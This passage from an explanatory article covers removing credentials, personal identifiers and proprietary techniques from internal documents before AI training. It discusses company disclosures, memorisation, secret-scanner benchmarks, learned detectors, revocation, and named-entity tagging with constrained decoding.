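# Removing secrets and sensitive details from internal documents before training AI models on them

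## What is in an internal corpus and why it is scrubbed

An internal corpus consists of an organisation's own code, messages, notes and records that it intends to use to train an AI model. Scrubbing means finding the sensitive material in that corpus and removing or replacing it before training. Three kinds of material cause most of the problems. Credentials, which security tools mostly call "secrets", are strings that grant access, such as passwords, tokens and API keys (codes that one program uses to prove to another that it may use a service). Personal identifiers are pieces of text that point to a particular person. Techniques are methods, such as a recipe for training a model, that give their holder an advantage over competitors. Plenty of software searches for credentials and personal identifiers, but tools for finding techniques are far less developed. This gap matters most to AI laboratories,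 whose notes and chat logs are full of techniques.

### Why organisations train on their own files

A language model is a program that learns to predict the next piece of a text. It is usually trained on the public web and books, and Tech Brew noted in August 2026 that the leading models had already taken in practically all of that material. An organisation's internal files are a new source of training text. Unlike a published paper, which presents a result without the dead ends, they record the order in which people tried things, what went wrong and what they decided to do next. Developers of AI agents, which are systems that carry out a task over many steps with little supervision, want such records, partly to build simulated workplaces where a model practises by trial and error.

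Companies also train models on their internal code because general models are bad at predicting the functions that the company's engineers use every day. A general model has been trained on many examples of popular public libraries but none of the company's private ones.

Developers can also buy internal documents, email and chat from other companies. Technology firms pay large sums for this material, according to Stenlund (2026) in *AI-bolag vill ha dina jobbmejl*, and a failed company's archive can be sold along with its other assets.

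### What the files contain

A code repository stores a project's current files along with their earlier versions. A password that someone added and later deleted is therefore still in the history, and a training set that includes the history includes the password. In chat, people paste error messages that contain keys, mention a colleague's illness, and argue about plans. Tickets, in which staff report faults and request work, often quote customers and include their email addresses. Design documents explain why a team chose one approach and dropped another. Experiment logs record the settings and results of each run, in a shorthand that their writers never meant outsiders to follow.

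Transcripts of AI agents are a newer part of internal corpora. When an agent works on an engineer's machine, the software running it can store its instructions, each command it ran and everything the command printed. A single command that lists the machine's environment variables (named settings that programs read when they start) can put a dozen credentials into the transcript, even though nobody typed them. Recordings of people at work raise a similar problem, because a raw keystroke log would contain the password that the screen shows only as dots.

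### What companies have disclosed

Meta is the best-documented case of a company gathering training data from its own staff. According to *Meta will start tracking employees’ screens and keystrokes to train AI tools* (Roytburg, 2026), in April 2026 it began installing software on US employees' work computers to capture mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots on a designated list of apps and websites. The immediate purpose was to teach models skills such as using dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts. In a memo quoted in Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*, Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, described a larger goal of agents that "primarily do the work" while employees direct and review them.

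Meta required most employees to take part in the programme, and about 1,600 signed a petition against it. In June, material the programme had collected became accessible across the company. The exposed files included private conversations, performance-related information and transcriptions, according to TechSpot's *Meta hits pause on AI training project after employee data became visible*. Meta paused the programme to investigate. It said it had designed the programme with privacy safeguards and had no indication that employees had accessed the data improperly. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) described the programme as suspended in mid-September.

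Less is public about Microsoft. In May 2026 The Information reported that the company sees its roughly 100,000 software engineers as an advantage over Anthropic and Cursor, two rivals in AI coding tools. GitHub, the code-hosting service that Microsoft owns, has itself confirmed using internal code to train its coding assistant, Copilot. GitHub's *The road to better completions* describes a training corpus of "public, and internal code" with nearly ten million repositories and more than 600 programming languages. It mentions curating the corpus and removing duplicates, but gives no figure for the internal share and doesn't mention removing credentials or names.

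The headline of that May article, *How Microsoft, Meta, xAI Get AI Training Data From Their Employees*, also named xAI, which created the chatbot Grok. In August Elon Musk told staff at SpaceX, which now develops Grok, that the model would train on the "sum total" of SpaceX's information, including their own work. *‘It will inherit your thoughts’* (Hong, 2026) noted that SpaceX had not explained which employee data it would include or how it would handle them, and Tech Brew found it unclear whether staff could opt out. It can also be unclear what counts as "internal" in such cases. While SpaceX was acquiring Cursor, Cursor employees looked into whether confidential data had reached SpaceX for training, according to The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training*.

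OpenAI reportedly asked contractors in January 2026 to upload real work products from previous jobs, with instructions to scrub confidential material first. The request leaves individual contractors to judge what is confidential in a former employer's documents. Roytburg's account of it is one of the few public mentions of scrubbing in this area. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* describes a system that can search internal documents, Slack messages and email to trace leaks. That report is about access and should not count as an example of training, since a model can read a file to answer a question without any change to its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned.

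Anthropic says in several documents that it trains models on internal data, but gives little detail. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes the company's documentation for its Claude 4 models, which lists "data we generated internally at Anthropic" among the training sources. The company's current notice on model training has a similar four-word entry. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for the model Claude Opus 5, adds that the company may use data derived from its employees' use of internal-only model versions. The summary also describes how Anthropic respects copyright opt-outs and removes illegal content when processing data. Anthropic entered "Not applicable" in the optional field for other information about data processing.

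Anthropic published that summary because Article 53(1)(d) of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to summarise their training content on an official template. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) explains that the requirement exists mainly so that people can exercise their rights over copyright and personal data. The template has headings for public datasets, third-party datasets, crawled pages, user data, synthetic data and other sources, but none specifically for a provider's own records. Anthropic put its sentence about employees under user data. AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* grades these summaries, and recent ones from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and Microsoft mostly get between C+ and D.

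Several developers have said that they train on internal material or may do so, but they have published almost nothing about how they scrub it. None of the company documents above names a tool, lists what staff remove from internal files or gives an error rate. Most of the evidence on how well scrubbing works therefore comes from public datasets and outside researchers.

### Where scrubbing falls

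Anthropic's training notice outlines the usual order of work. Staff gather and filter material, then prepare it for pre-training, the stage in which a model learns the patterns of language and basic facts. Preparation can include removing repeated portions and converting the text into tokens, the short chunks that a model processes. After pre-training, staff refine the model with examples and feedback.

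Scrubbing should happen after the documents are gathered and before they are converted to tokens, while the files are still readable text with their names, folders and dates attached. A detector marks spans (continuous stretches of text) that it classifies as sensitive. Software then redacts each span by deleting it or replacing it with a mask, a type label such as "[NAME]" or an invented substitute.

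There are good reasons to scrub documents early. Meta's exposure occurred in its store of collected data and didn't involve a model's output, so scrubbing just before training would not have protected the files already in that store. Training is also hard to undo, because a trained model has no line of text to delete as a file does. Anthropic warns in its notice that technical complexity may prevent it from correcting wrong personal information in a model's output. It adds that it may reuse the same material for newer models, so a credential missed once could enter several models.

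### Memorisation

The risk from the model itself is memorisation: its retention of particular training text or facts so that someone can later draw them out. It follows from how training works. For a passage of tokens x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, training tries to reduce the loss

L = −Σ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

which is large when the model gives a low probability to the token that actually comes next. With most text, a model can lower the loss by learning regularities, such as grammar or the habits of a programming language. A random access key has no regularities. The only way to make its next character probable is to retain the characters.

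A model memorizes repeated text more readily because each occurrence adds to the training loss and adjusts the weights towards that text. A passage that occurs 200 times gets 200 such adjustments per pass through the data, while a string that occurs once gets one, which updates from other text may partly overwrite. Internal files contain a lot of repetition because teams copy one configuration file into dozens of repositories and each email reply quotes the messages before it. Anthropic states in its notice that preparation steps such as removing repeated portions can reduce the likelihood of a model reproducing its training text. Removing repeats helps less when the same key appears in 200 files that otherwise differ, because a program that compares whole files finds no duplicates.

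Models can memorise training data even when the corpus is not huge. In *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) recovered personal details from models after fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, specialised dataset.

Rabin, McGregor and Judd (2025), in *Malicious and Unintentional Disclosure Risks in Large Language Models for Code Generation*, distinguish two ways models disclose such material. In malicious disclosure, an attacker who knows part of the training data prompts the model for the rest. In unintentional disclosure, a user asks for ordinary code and also receives someone's key or email address. The researchers tested two releases of OLMo-7B, a small and now old open model whose training data are public. The newer release used code that its compilers had filtered for personal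 information. The number of code snippets with email addresses was 91% lower than in the older dataset, and the number with secret keys was 65% lower. Phone numbers rose by 69%, although the dataset had only about 4% more snippets. Rabin and colleagues suspect that the filtering had never covered phone numbers.

The effect on the models was mixed. With ten attempts per prompt, unintentional disclosure fell from about 0.54% of cases to 0.1%, while malicious disclosure rose by 29%, to 2.41%. These rates are low, but they could still produce many disclosures in a popular service that handles millions of prompts. They also come from text that was already public. Disclosure from an internal corpus is more serious, because the model may be an outsider's only way to reach the text. A model can also disclose a technique without repeating the text word for word, for example by giving the right setting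 in its own phrasing.

### Precision, recall and F1

Precision and recall measure how well a detector works. Precision is the share of flagged items that are sensitive, and recall is the share of sensitive items that the detector flags. Suppose a corpus holds 100 credentials, and a scanner flags 120 strings, of which 90 are real credentials. Its precision is 90/120, or 75%. Its recall is 90/100, or 90%, so the ten credentials it missed stay in the corpus.

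F1 combines the two in their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.90 / 1.65 ≈ 0.82.

F1 gives false alarms and misses equal weight, so it is rather poorly suited to scrubbing, where a false alarm removes some harmless text but a miss can put a working password into a model. A second scanner with 90% precision and 75% recall would have the same F1 but would leave 25 credentials behind instead of 10. Recall is also harder to measure than precision. Anyone can check the 120 flagged strings, but to know that there were 100 credentials, someone has to read the corpus, or a fair sample of it, and find them all.

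### One note, five sensitive items

The following research note is invented, but it resembles what a training team might write in a log or a chat channel:

> Priya Raman restarted run 14 from step 48k after the loss spiked. HF_TOKEN=hf_[token]. The data is in /mnt/atlas/mix_v7. Raising the code share from 12% to 19% fixed the spike; the schedule we tried in March did not.

In the note, a training run became unstable, a researcher returned to a saved copy of the model from step 48,000, and a change to the training data fixed the problem. The note contains an access token for Hugging Face, which is a credential for a site where people share models and datasets. The brackets stand in for the rest of the token. The note also contains a person's name and, in the folder path, a project name, Atlas. The new code share, 19%, is a configuration value. The last clause is a negative result, since it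 describes a schedule (a plan for changing some setting as training proceeds) that did not help.

Even a reader who knows no English and nothing about machine learning can recognise the credential by its form, from the label "HF_TOKEN" and the prefix "hf_". A few lines of code can find it too.

Whether a word is a personal identifier depends on whether it refers to a person. "Raman" is a person's name but also a kind of spectroscopy, and "Atlas" could be a project or a surname. The surrounding sentence usually makes the meaning clear. For example, if a sentence says that Raman restarted a training run, "Raman" is a person and not a folder. Project names also depend on context, but they refer to an undertaking.

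Sensitive techniques can be recognised only by their meaning and their value. "19%" looks like any other percentage. To see that it is sensitive, a reader must understand that the sentence reports a fix for instability, and know that competitors have not found the fix and would gain from it. If another laboratory had published the same ratio a year earlier, the sentence would give nothing away. The final clause is even harder to recognise as sensitive, because it has no numbers or names and almost no technical terms. It could still save a rival weeks of work if the rival can find out what the March schedule was, which may be recorded in a different file.

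## Credentials and the scanners that look for them

Credentials are urgent to scrub because anyone who holds a working one can use the account, database or service that accepts it. They are easy to define, since a string either grants access or doesn't, but files are full of strings that look like credentials and grant nothing. A commit hash, which the version-control program Git computes to identify each saved change, is 40 random-looking characters. A placeholder such as "your-api-key-here" marks where a user should paste a real key. Documentation often prints sample keys in the right format. A revoked key has the same text it had before the provider disabled it.

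Strings that only look like credentials far outnumber real ones. *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools* (Basak, Cox and colleagues, 2023) used a benchmark called SecretBench, which contains 97,479 candidate strings from 818 public code repositories. Two researchers labelled the candidates by hand and judged only 15,084 to be real credentials. The largest group, 66,690 random strings and identifiers such as commit hashes, included 524 real credentials.

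Even people can disagree about whether a string is sensitive. In *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models*, Rahman, Wahab and colleagues (2025) examined strings that their detector appeared to have missed. Several were public keys or test tokens that SecretBench's labellers had marked as sensitive and the detector had classed as harmless.

### Patterns and keywords

A secret scanner usually starts with regular expressions, which are patterns that describe a string's format. Many providers give their keys a fixed prefix and set of characters. One rule for the payment company Stripe, for example, matches "sk" or "pk", then "test" or "live", then 10 to 32 letters or digits, with underscores between the three parts. Ordinary text almost never matches this rule by chance, but Basak and colleagues point out that a dummy key made of the correct prefix and a row of ones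 does.

A rule also has to specify where the key ends, and a mistake there can make a scanner miss whole classes of credential. Mishra (2026), in *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection*, generated keys in the formats that scanners' rules describe and put them in twelve contexts. Gitleaks, a popular open-source scanner, found keys in plain assignments, but when the key was a function argument, as in f(KEY), it missed six of the nine credential types it otherwise recognised. Its rules for those types accepted a key only if it was followed by a space, a quotation mark, a semicolon or one of a few other characters. The list did not include closing parentheses, commas or ampersands, so the rules also missed keys in the middle of a web address, where keys commonly leak.

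Mishra's own scanner had a different fault. Its rule for SendGrid, an email service, failed on keys that end in a hyphen, which should be about one in 64. The first fix handled those keys but broke the rule for keys followed by a hyphen. Tests had missed both scanners' faults because the test files always put the key in the same tidy position.

Many credentials have no prefix. A database password can be almost any string, so scanners rely on the words around it. For example, GitGuardian's *generic high entropy secret* rule requires a variable name that contains "secret", "token", "api key", "credential" or "auth", followed by an assignment sign such as "=" or ":" and then a value. The value must have at least 16 characters from a permitted set and look random.

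Searching for secrets near keywords can produce false positives. One scanner, TruffleHog, searched for GitLab tokens by matching strings of 20 to 22 characters near the word "gitlab". It reported "add-a-file-using-the-", which was part of the URL of a GitLab help page.

### Entropy

Scanners commonly test whether a string looks random by computing its Shannon entropy, which measures how varied its characters are. If p(c) is the share of the string made up of the character c, the entropy in bits per character is

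H = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c),

where the sum runs over the different characters in the string. The word "password" has eight characters. Six of them (p, a, w, o, r and d) occur once, so each has a share of 1/8 and adds 1/8 × 3 = 0.375 bits. The letter s occurs twice and adds 1/4 × 2 = 0.5 bits. The total is 6 × 0.375 + 0.5 = 2.75 bits.

Gitleaks has used an entropy cutoff of 3.5 bits for credentials without a known format, according to *Rare Not Random*, an article by the maintainer of its successor, Betterleaks. A rule with that cutoff doesn't flag "password" or any other string shorter than 12 characters, however random, because a string of n characters can have an entropy of at most log₂ n bits.

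The entropy rule can flag harmless hashes. Commit hashes consist of hexadecimal digits (0 to 9 and a to f), and *detect-secrets*, another open-source scanner, flags hexadecimal strings above 3.0 bits by default. One commit hash that scanners wrongly reported in the study by Basak and colleagues scores about 3.8. A string of ordinary words, "ThisIsAReallyLongString", scores about 4.1 bits, almost the same as a random-looking 47-character string in that study.

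*Rare Not Random* proposes measuring rarity instead. A language model's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, turns common words into single tokens but breaks unfamiliar strings into fragments. Dividing a string's length by its number of tokens therefore gives a low number for random keys. One 24-character key became 22 tokens, or 1.1 characters per token, while "password" is one token of eight characters.

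The article compared the two filters on strings from CredData, a benchmark of labelled credentials from public code. Entropy with a cutoff of 3.5 bits had 70.4% recall and 21.1% precision, while the token measure had 98.6% recall and 57.3% precision. The comparison covered only strings that the dataset had already marked out, so these figures exclude anything an earlier pattern would have missed. Both measures still miss passwords chosen because they are easy to remember, such as "password123".

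### Live checks

Some scanners can test a candidate string by sending it to the service it seems to belong to. If the service accepts it, the credential is live. This filters out hashes, placeholders, sample keys and revoked keys.

Truffle Security, the company that develops TruffleHog, ran the tool with live checks on the December 2024 archive of Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages that is widely used for training. *Research finds 12,000 ‘Live’ API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data* (Leon, 2025) reports that the archive held 400 terabytes of data from 2.67 billion pages, and that TruffleHog found 11,908 live credentials spread over 2.76 million pages. About 63% of the credentials appeared on more than one page, and one key for the service WalkScore appeared 57,029 times. Repetition on that scale makes a model much more likely to memorise a credential.

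Despite the article's title, the scan covered Common Crawl, not any company's own training set. Leon had no access to those training sets, and a developer may filter the archive before using it. But the count includes only credentials that TruffleHog recognised and a service then confirmed. Leon says far more strings resembled credentials but were not confirmed.

A live check is less useful as the final test for an internal corpus. The machine that runs the scanner may have no connection to an internal database, and a service that is down today may accept the same password tomorrow. A failed check is therefore weak grounds for leaving a string in. Even dead keys are worth removing, because a model trained on code with keys written into it may learn to write code that way.

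Some credentials come in pairs, such as an Amazon Web Services key, which has an identifier and a secret part. In Mishra's tests, which ran with live checks switched off, TruffleHog always reported the identifier when the secret part was in the same file, but never when the identifier appeared alone. An organisation that cuts documents into short pieces before scanning could separate the two parts and miss the key.

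### What scanners found in 2023

Basak and colleagues ran nine scanners over the SecretBench repositories, including their full Git histories where the tool allowed it. They measured recall both as the share of distinct credentials a scanner found at least once in their repository and as the share of all copies it found in the right commit, file and line. These two figures can differ a lot because the 15,084 real credentials in the benchmark were copies of only 4,457 distinct strings.

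| Scanner | Precision | Recall, distinct credentials | Recall, every copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub's scanner | 75% | 36% | 3% |
| Gitleaks | 46% | 88% | 86% |
| "Commercial X" (vendor unnamed) | 25% | 48% | 22% |
| TruffleHog | 6% | 52% | 31% |
| SpectralOps | under 1% | 67% | not measured |

No scanner did well on both precision and recall. Three out of four alerts from GitHub's scanner were correct, but it missed most of the credentials. SpectralOps raised about 1.5 million alerts, of which 4,777 were correct. The tools also found different credentials, so running several would catch more than running the best one. The researchers traced misses to faulty patterns, missing rules and skipped file types. One scanner ignored HTML files to avoid false alarms, although HTML was among the five file types with the most credentials.

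A security team often needs a scanner to find each credential only once, since one alert is enough to get a key revoked. Scrubbing requires finding every copy, because any copy left behind goes into training. The very low figure for GitHub's scanner may partly reflect how it reports results, since a tool that lists each credential once will score badly on finding every copy even if it could recognise the others. Software can catch some of the missed copies by searching the whole corpus for exact matches to every string a scanner reports.

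These results are for older versions of the tools, and newer versions have different rules. SecretBench would also make any version of a scanner look better than it is. It includes only candidates that matched at least one of 761 regular expressions, so scanners aren't penalized for missing credentials that none of those expressions match. Only 150 of its 15,084 real credentials are passwords, while 5,789 are private keys, which are easier to detect because they normally begin with an unmistakable header line.

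CredData has a very different mix of credentials, about 30% of which are passwords. *Detecting Hard-Coded Credentials in Software Repositories via LLMs* (Biringa and Kul, 2025) reproduces scores for several scanners on that benchmark. Gitleaks has a recall of 24% on CredData, compared with 88% on SecretBench. The version and the counting method may account for some of that gap, but it is so wide that a recall figure means little without the name of the benchmark.

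### Learned classifiers

The newer approach is to have a language model read the text around a candidate. Rahman and colleagues took candidates that SecretBench's patterns had found and gave each one to a model with a 200-character window of surrounding code. The model classified the string as a credential or harmless. Their best version was Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model they fine-tuned on 24,000 labelled examples. On a test set of 1,500 credentials and 1,500 harmless strings, it missed 37 credentials and raised four false alarms, for an F1 of 0.985. Without fine-tuning, the same model reached only 0.79, even with several examples in its prompt.

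The test had equal numbers of credentials and look-alikes, whereas SecretBench as a whole has more than five look-alikes for each credential. GPT-4o, a larger model tested without examples or fine-tuning, had a precision of 82% on the balanced set. With the same error rates on the full benchmark, its precision would fall to about 46%. The fine-tuned model makes so few false alarms that its precision would stay above 98%.

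Two other features of the test are harder to correct for. The test gave the model only strings that a pattern had already caught, so its 97.5% recall covers only the second stage of a scanner. The benchmark also contains many copies of the same credentials, so a random split can put the same credential in both the training and test sets.

Biringa and Kul report the same headline F1, 0.985, for a detector built on the older model GPT-2, with an average of 0.973 over five runs. Their comparison with ordinary scanners is doubtful because the detector sorts its input into eight types of credential, and they describe no category for harmless strings. Telling a password from a private key is much easier than finding either in a repository.

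OpenAI's Privacy Filter is a small model that labels every token in a text as harmless or as one of eight kinds of sensitive material, including credentials, so it doesn't need a pattern to pick out candidates first. OpenAI (2026) reports in its April model card that the filter flagged 96.5% of the credential tokens in CredData with a precision of 74.7%, which means about a quarter of the tokens it flagged were harmless. When the test required the exact beginning and end of each credential, F1 dropped from 0.84 to 0.62. A misplaced boundary can leave part of a key in the text after scrubbing.

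A separate test used short artificial sentences to measure how much the model depends on nearby words. Recall was 70.8% when a phrase before the credential identified it, 41.6% when the phrase came after, and 36.1% when there was no phrase. Precision was close to 100% throughout, so nearly all the model's errors were missed credentials.

The 96.5% and 36.1% figures come from different kinds of data, so the drop between them does not measure the effect of removing a clue. The first comes from real code, where variable names, quotation marks and file layout all help, and the second comes from isolated strings that another model wrote. The fair comparison is within the artificial set, where an announcement beforehand roughly doubled recall.

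Privacy Filter's 96.5% is also not directly comparable to the 88% that Basak and colleagues measured for Gitleaks, because the benchmarks differ and the first figure counts tokens while the second counts credentials. For example, a corpus might contain one private key of 1,000 tokens and ten passwords of four tokens each. A detector that finds the key but misses every password has a token recall of 1,000/1,040, or 96%, even though it has found only one of the eleven credentials.

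### BigCode's pipeline

BigCode, an open research project that trained models on public code, has documented its scrubbing in a way that the companies in the previous section have not. *SantaCoder* (2023) describes the first version, which ran detect-secrets over the corpus to find keys. The team turned off the keyword rules because they flagged the word "password" instead of actual passwords. The entropy rules flagged file paths and web addresses, so the team added a filter that kept only strings that looked like gibberish. Hashes still caused false alarms. To avoid corrupting files, the pipeline removed no keys from any file that mentioned "sha" or "hash" on more than 2% of its lines, so a real key in such a file would have stayed in the training data.

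For the next model, the team trained its own detector, StarPII. According to *StarCoder* (2023), 1,399 paid workers in 35 countries marked 22,950 credentials and personal identifiers in 12,000 code files, but only 308 were keys. To get more examples, the team had earlier models label another 18,000 files. Those labels included many false keys and passwords, so the team kept a key or password only if a trigger word such as "key", "auth" or "pwd" appeared in the 100 characters before it.

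On a test set with 118 keys, regular expressions combined with detect-secrets had a precision of 3.6% and a recall of 49%. StarPII had a precision of 62% and a recall of 81%, so it still missed about one key in five. *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (2023) gives StarPII's F1 as 90%, which fits the results for names, email addresses and IP addresses, but the F1 for keys was 70%.

A year later, *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) applied StarPII, unchanged, to code, discussions of code changes, issue reports and the question site Stack Overflow. The workers had labelled source code for StarPII, so its published error rates may not hold for conversation. The paper redacted names, keys and email addresses in documentation, but not passwords.

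### Prose, agent files, notebooks and Git history

Issue reports, in which people describe faults, show why secrets are hard to find in conversation. *Secret Leak Detection in Software Issue Reports using LLMs* (2024) describes them as a mixture of ordinary sentences, logs, error messages, commands and code. A password in a sentence such as "the staging box still takes bluebird7" has no prefix, quotation marks or equals sign. *IssueGuard* (Rahman, Ahmed and Wahab, 2026) presents a browser extension that warns people before they post a report containing a secret. It combines patterns with a classifier that uses the context, and has an F1 of 92.7%, somewhat below the best scores on code. It still begins with a pattern, and a pattern loose enough to catch "bluebird7" would also match a large share of ordinary words and product names.

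AI agents can use add-ons called "skills", which combine plain-language instructions with scripts. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 17,022 skills and found 520 that exposed credentials, through carelessness or by design. In 76.3% of the cases, a reviewer had to read the instructions and the code together to see the problem. Leftover debugging statements that printed a credential caused 73.5% of the problems due to carelessness. Agent software passes printed output to the model, so the credential ends up in the transcript even if the script contained no key.

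Notebooks, which researchers use heavily, have a similar weakness because they store code, notes and the output of each step in one document. If someone prints an access token to check it and then deletes the line of code, the token can remain in the saved output, and a scrubber that reads only the code would miss it. BigCode's corpus for StarCoder included 668,743 notebooks arranged as pairs of text and code, along with any output.

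A training set made from Git commits can make a deleted credential more prominent. A commit records what changed, so the commit that removes a password shows it in the "before" version, possibly with a message explaining what it was for. Chen and colleagues found that credentials developers had removed from 107 repositories persisted in more than 50 independent copies. Scanners can also miss encoded credentials. One skill in that study stored a credential in base64, a common way of rewriting data as plain characters, which hides any prefix that a pattern would match. Mishra lists such encodings among the cases that the boundary tests did not cover.

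### Revoking what the scanner missed

A missed credential is a real danger. In *Practical Secrets Extraction Against Black-Box LLMs*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) recovered memorised credentials from three deployed AI systems. An organisation can end the danger without changing the model. The provider cancels the old credential and issues a new one, and staff update the programs that use it. The model may still reproduce the old string, but no service will accept it. After the Common Crawl scan, Truffle Security couldn't contact roughly 12,000 website owners one by one, so it went to the providers whose customers were most affected. According to Leon, they revoked or replaced several thousand keys.

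Revoking a key can't undo what someone did with it while it worked, and a revoked private key will still decrypt old files that an intruder has already copied. An organisation also has to know which credentials to revoke, and it may not know about those the scanner missed. It can avoid this problem by replacing every credential that was in use during the period its corpus covers. This is easier if credentials expire after a few hours, since most of them will be useless before training begins.

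Revocation works because a credential is useful only while some service accepts it, and the service can stop accepting it. Names and techniques can't be revoked this way. If a model reveals that a particular employee was ill, the employee's medical history can't be replaced as a password can. If it reveals that raising the code share of a data mixture to 19% fixed an unstable training run, a competitor can use the fix from then on, even if the laboratory changes its own recipe. The remaining option would be to remove the specific information from the trained weights, which *The BigCode Project Governance Card* calls "an open technical challenge".

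## Personal identifiers and how software recognises them

Personal identifiers can be direct or indirect. A direct identifier, such as a full name, personal email address or passport number, points to one person more or less on its own. An indirect identifier, such as a job title or home town, can't identify anyone alone but can when combined with other details. If a chat message mentions "the only Finnish speaker on the data team", colleagues will know who it is even though the message doesn't include a name.

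The definition of personal data in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), quoted by Ganado Advocates (2025), covers people who can be identified "directly or indirectly". Whether a detail identifies someone can also depend on who holds it. For example, an employer's personnel department can tell whose staff number it is looking at, but a stranger can't. SKW Schwarz's *ECJ Confirms the Concept of Relative Personal Data* (2025) reports that the EU's Court of Justice accepted a version of this point in September 2025, finding that data with the names replaced may be anonymous for a third party who lacks the knowledge to reverse the replacement.

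Most detection software has a narrower target. Microsoft's documentation for Presidio, a widely used open-source tool, defines the spans the tool looks for as text that can "directly identify an individual". *Privasis* (2026) likewise describes work on direct identifiers as finding and redacting names, addresses, dates, account numbers and similar fields. *LeakageBench* (2026), a benchmark of document images, goes further and groups its labels as direct, linkage and contextual. But a detector that marks spans is badly suited to indirect identifiers, because a combination of harmless words identifies the Finnish speaker.

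### Rules combined with named-entity recognition

Named-entity recognition means labelling the parts of a text that name people, places, organisations, dates and similar details. A model learns to do this from texts in which people have already marked the names. Presidio combines such a model with rules similar to those in secret scanners. According to Microsoft's *Presidio Analyzer*, the tool runs a set of "recognizers", each responsible for one or more types of identifier. Some use regular expressions, which suit phone numbers and email addresses. Names have no fixed format, so Presidio uses the recognition model to find them.

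Each match gets a confidence score, which nearby words can raise. Microsoft's *Example 6* builds a recognizer for American postcodes. Its pattern matches any five digits, so each match starts with a score of only 0.01. If "zip" or "zipcode" appears nearby, Presidio adds 0.35 and then raises the result to a minimum of 0.4. The context word can also come from outside the text, such as from a table column's heading. In a training log, the same pattern would match every five-digit step count. The low score would normally keep these from being flagged as postcodes, but in "unpack the zip from step 48000", the word "zip" would raise the score even though it refers to a file.

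This design lets people read and change the rules. An organisation can give Presidio a list of terms to flag every time, such as its staff directory, and another list of terms to leave alone. However, named-entity recognition finds names whether or not they are private. Savkin, Ionov and Konovalov (2025) point out in *SPY* that Presidio labels all names alike, even though some need no protection, such as the name in "Satya Nadella is CEO of Microsoft Corp."

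### Token classifiers

Privacy Filter, the OpenAI model from the previous section, is a token classifier that labels a whole text in a single pass. OpenAI started from a small generative model and replaced the layer that predicts the next token with one that scores labels. It also changed the model's attention, the mechanism that brings in information from other tokens, to cover the text after a token as well as before it. This helps the model recognise names in sentences like "Raman restarted run 14", where the evidence that Raman is a person comes after the name.

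Each layer of the model covers up to 128 tokens on either side of a given token, so information from further away has to pass through several layers. In one of OpenAI's tests, a user says that "marigold" will stand for an electricity account number and gives the number much later. Recall fell as the distance between the statement and the number grew.

Privacy Filter's eight categories are private people's names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, URLs, dates, account numbers and credentials. None covers project names, so "Atlas" would stay in the invented research note even if the model made no mistakes.

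To mark where spans start and stop, the model uses five kinds of tag. B marks the token that begins a span, I a token inside it, E the token that ends it, S a span of a single token, and O a token outside any span. All except O come in a version for each category, which gives 8 × 4 + 1 = 33 possible tags. Suppose the tokenizer splits "Priya" into "Pri" and "ya" and keeps "Raman" whole. The correct tags for the note's first sentence are then as follows, with the three tags on the name belonging to the category for people:

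> Pri/B ya/I Raman/E restarted/O run/O 14/O from/O step/O 48k/O after/O the/O loss/O spiked/O ./O

The tag S doesn't occur here. It would mark "Raman" if the writer had left out the first name.

Now suppose that "Raman" confuses the classifier, since it is also a kind of spectroscopy, and that the model gives these invented probabilities:

| Token | B | I | E | S | O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pri | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
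| ya | 0 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Raman | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.55 |

Software that picks the most likely tag for each token separately gets B, I, O, which opens a span but never closes it. Programs repair broken sequences in different ways, so one might discard the whole span while another redacts "Priya" and leaves the surname in the text. *iobes* (2020) illustrates the problem with "First National Bank", where one wrong tag on the middle word produces different spans depending on the repair method.

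The remedy is to choose the tags together. A tag of type B or I must come before an I or E of the same category, and anything else may come only before a B, S or O. The decoder looks for the permitted sequence y₁, …, yₙ with the highest score

Σ log pₜ(yₜ) + Σ a(yₜ₋₁, yₜ),

where pₜ(yₜ) is the probability of the tag yₜ at token t, and a is a score for moving from one tag to the next. *Constrained Decoding for Computationally Efficient Named Entity Recognition Taggers* (2020) sets a to a large negative number for forbidden moves, which rules them out. If a is zero for all other moves, the best sequence is simply the permitted one with the highest product of probabilities. Here B, I, E has 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.40 = 0.288. The runner-up, B, E, O, would redact only "Priya" and has 0.90 × 0.15 × 0.55 ≈ 0.074. The decoder therefore chooses the full name, even though O was the likeliest tag for "Raman"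 alone.

A text of *n* tokens has 33ⁿ possible tag sequences, far too many to check one by one. The Viterbi algorithm instead moves through the text and keeps, for each tag, only the best sequence so far that ends in that tag. Privacy Filter also has six adjustable values that form part of *a*. A user can change them to make it easier to start and continue spans, for example, which raises recall but lowers precision.

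Decoding guarantees that spans are well formed, but they can still be wrong. A sequence labelled entirely O, meaning outside any span, is also well formed, yet it misses every identifier in the text. When OpenAI broke a link to someone's profile over several lines, the model returned two well-formed spans for people, "marissa" and "carter-1987", instead of one span for the link.

### Models that take the category names as input

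Privacy Filter's categories are fixed during training, whereas models in the GLiNER family receive the category names along with the text. For example, a user might supply a sentence and the list "email", "phone_number", "person", and the model would return the spans that match any of the three with enough confidence. In *GLiNER2-PII*, Zaratiana, Lewis and Hurn-Maloney (2026) fine-tuned a model from this family on 4,910 synthetic texts labelled with 42 types of identifier. The model accepts a written description of each type as well as its name.

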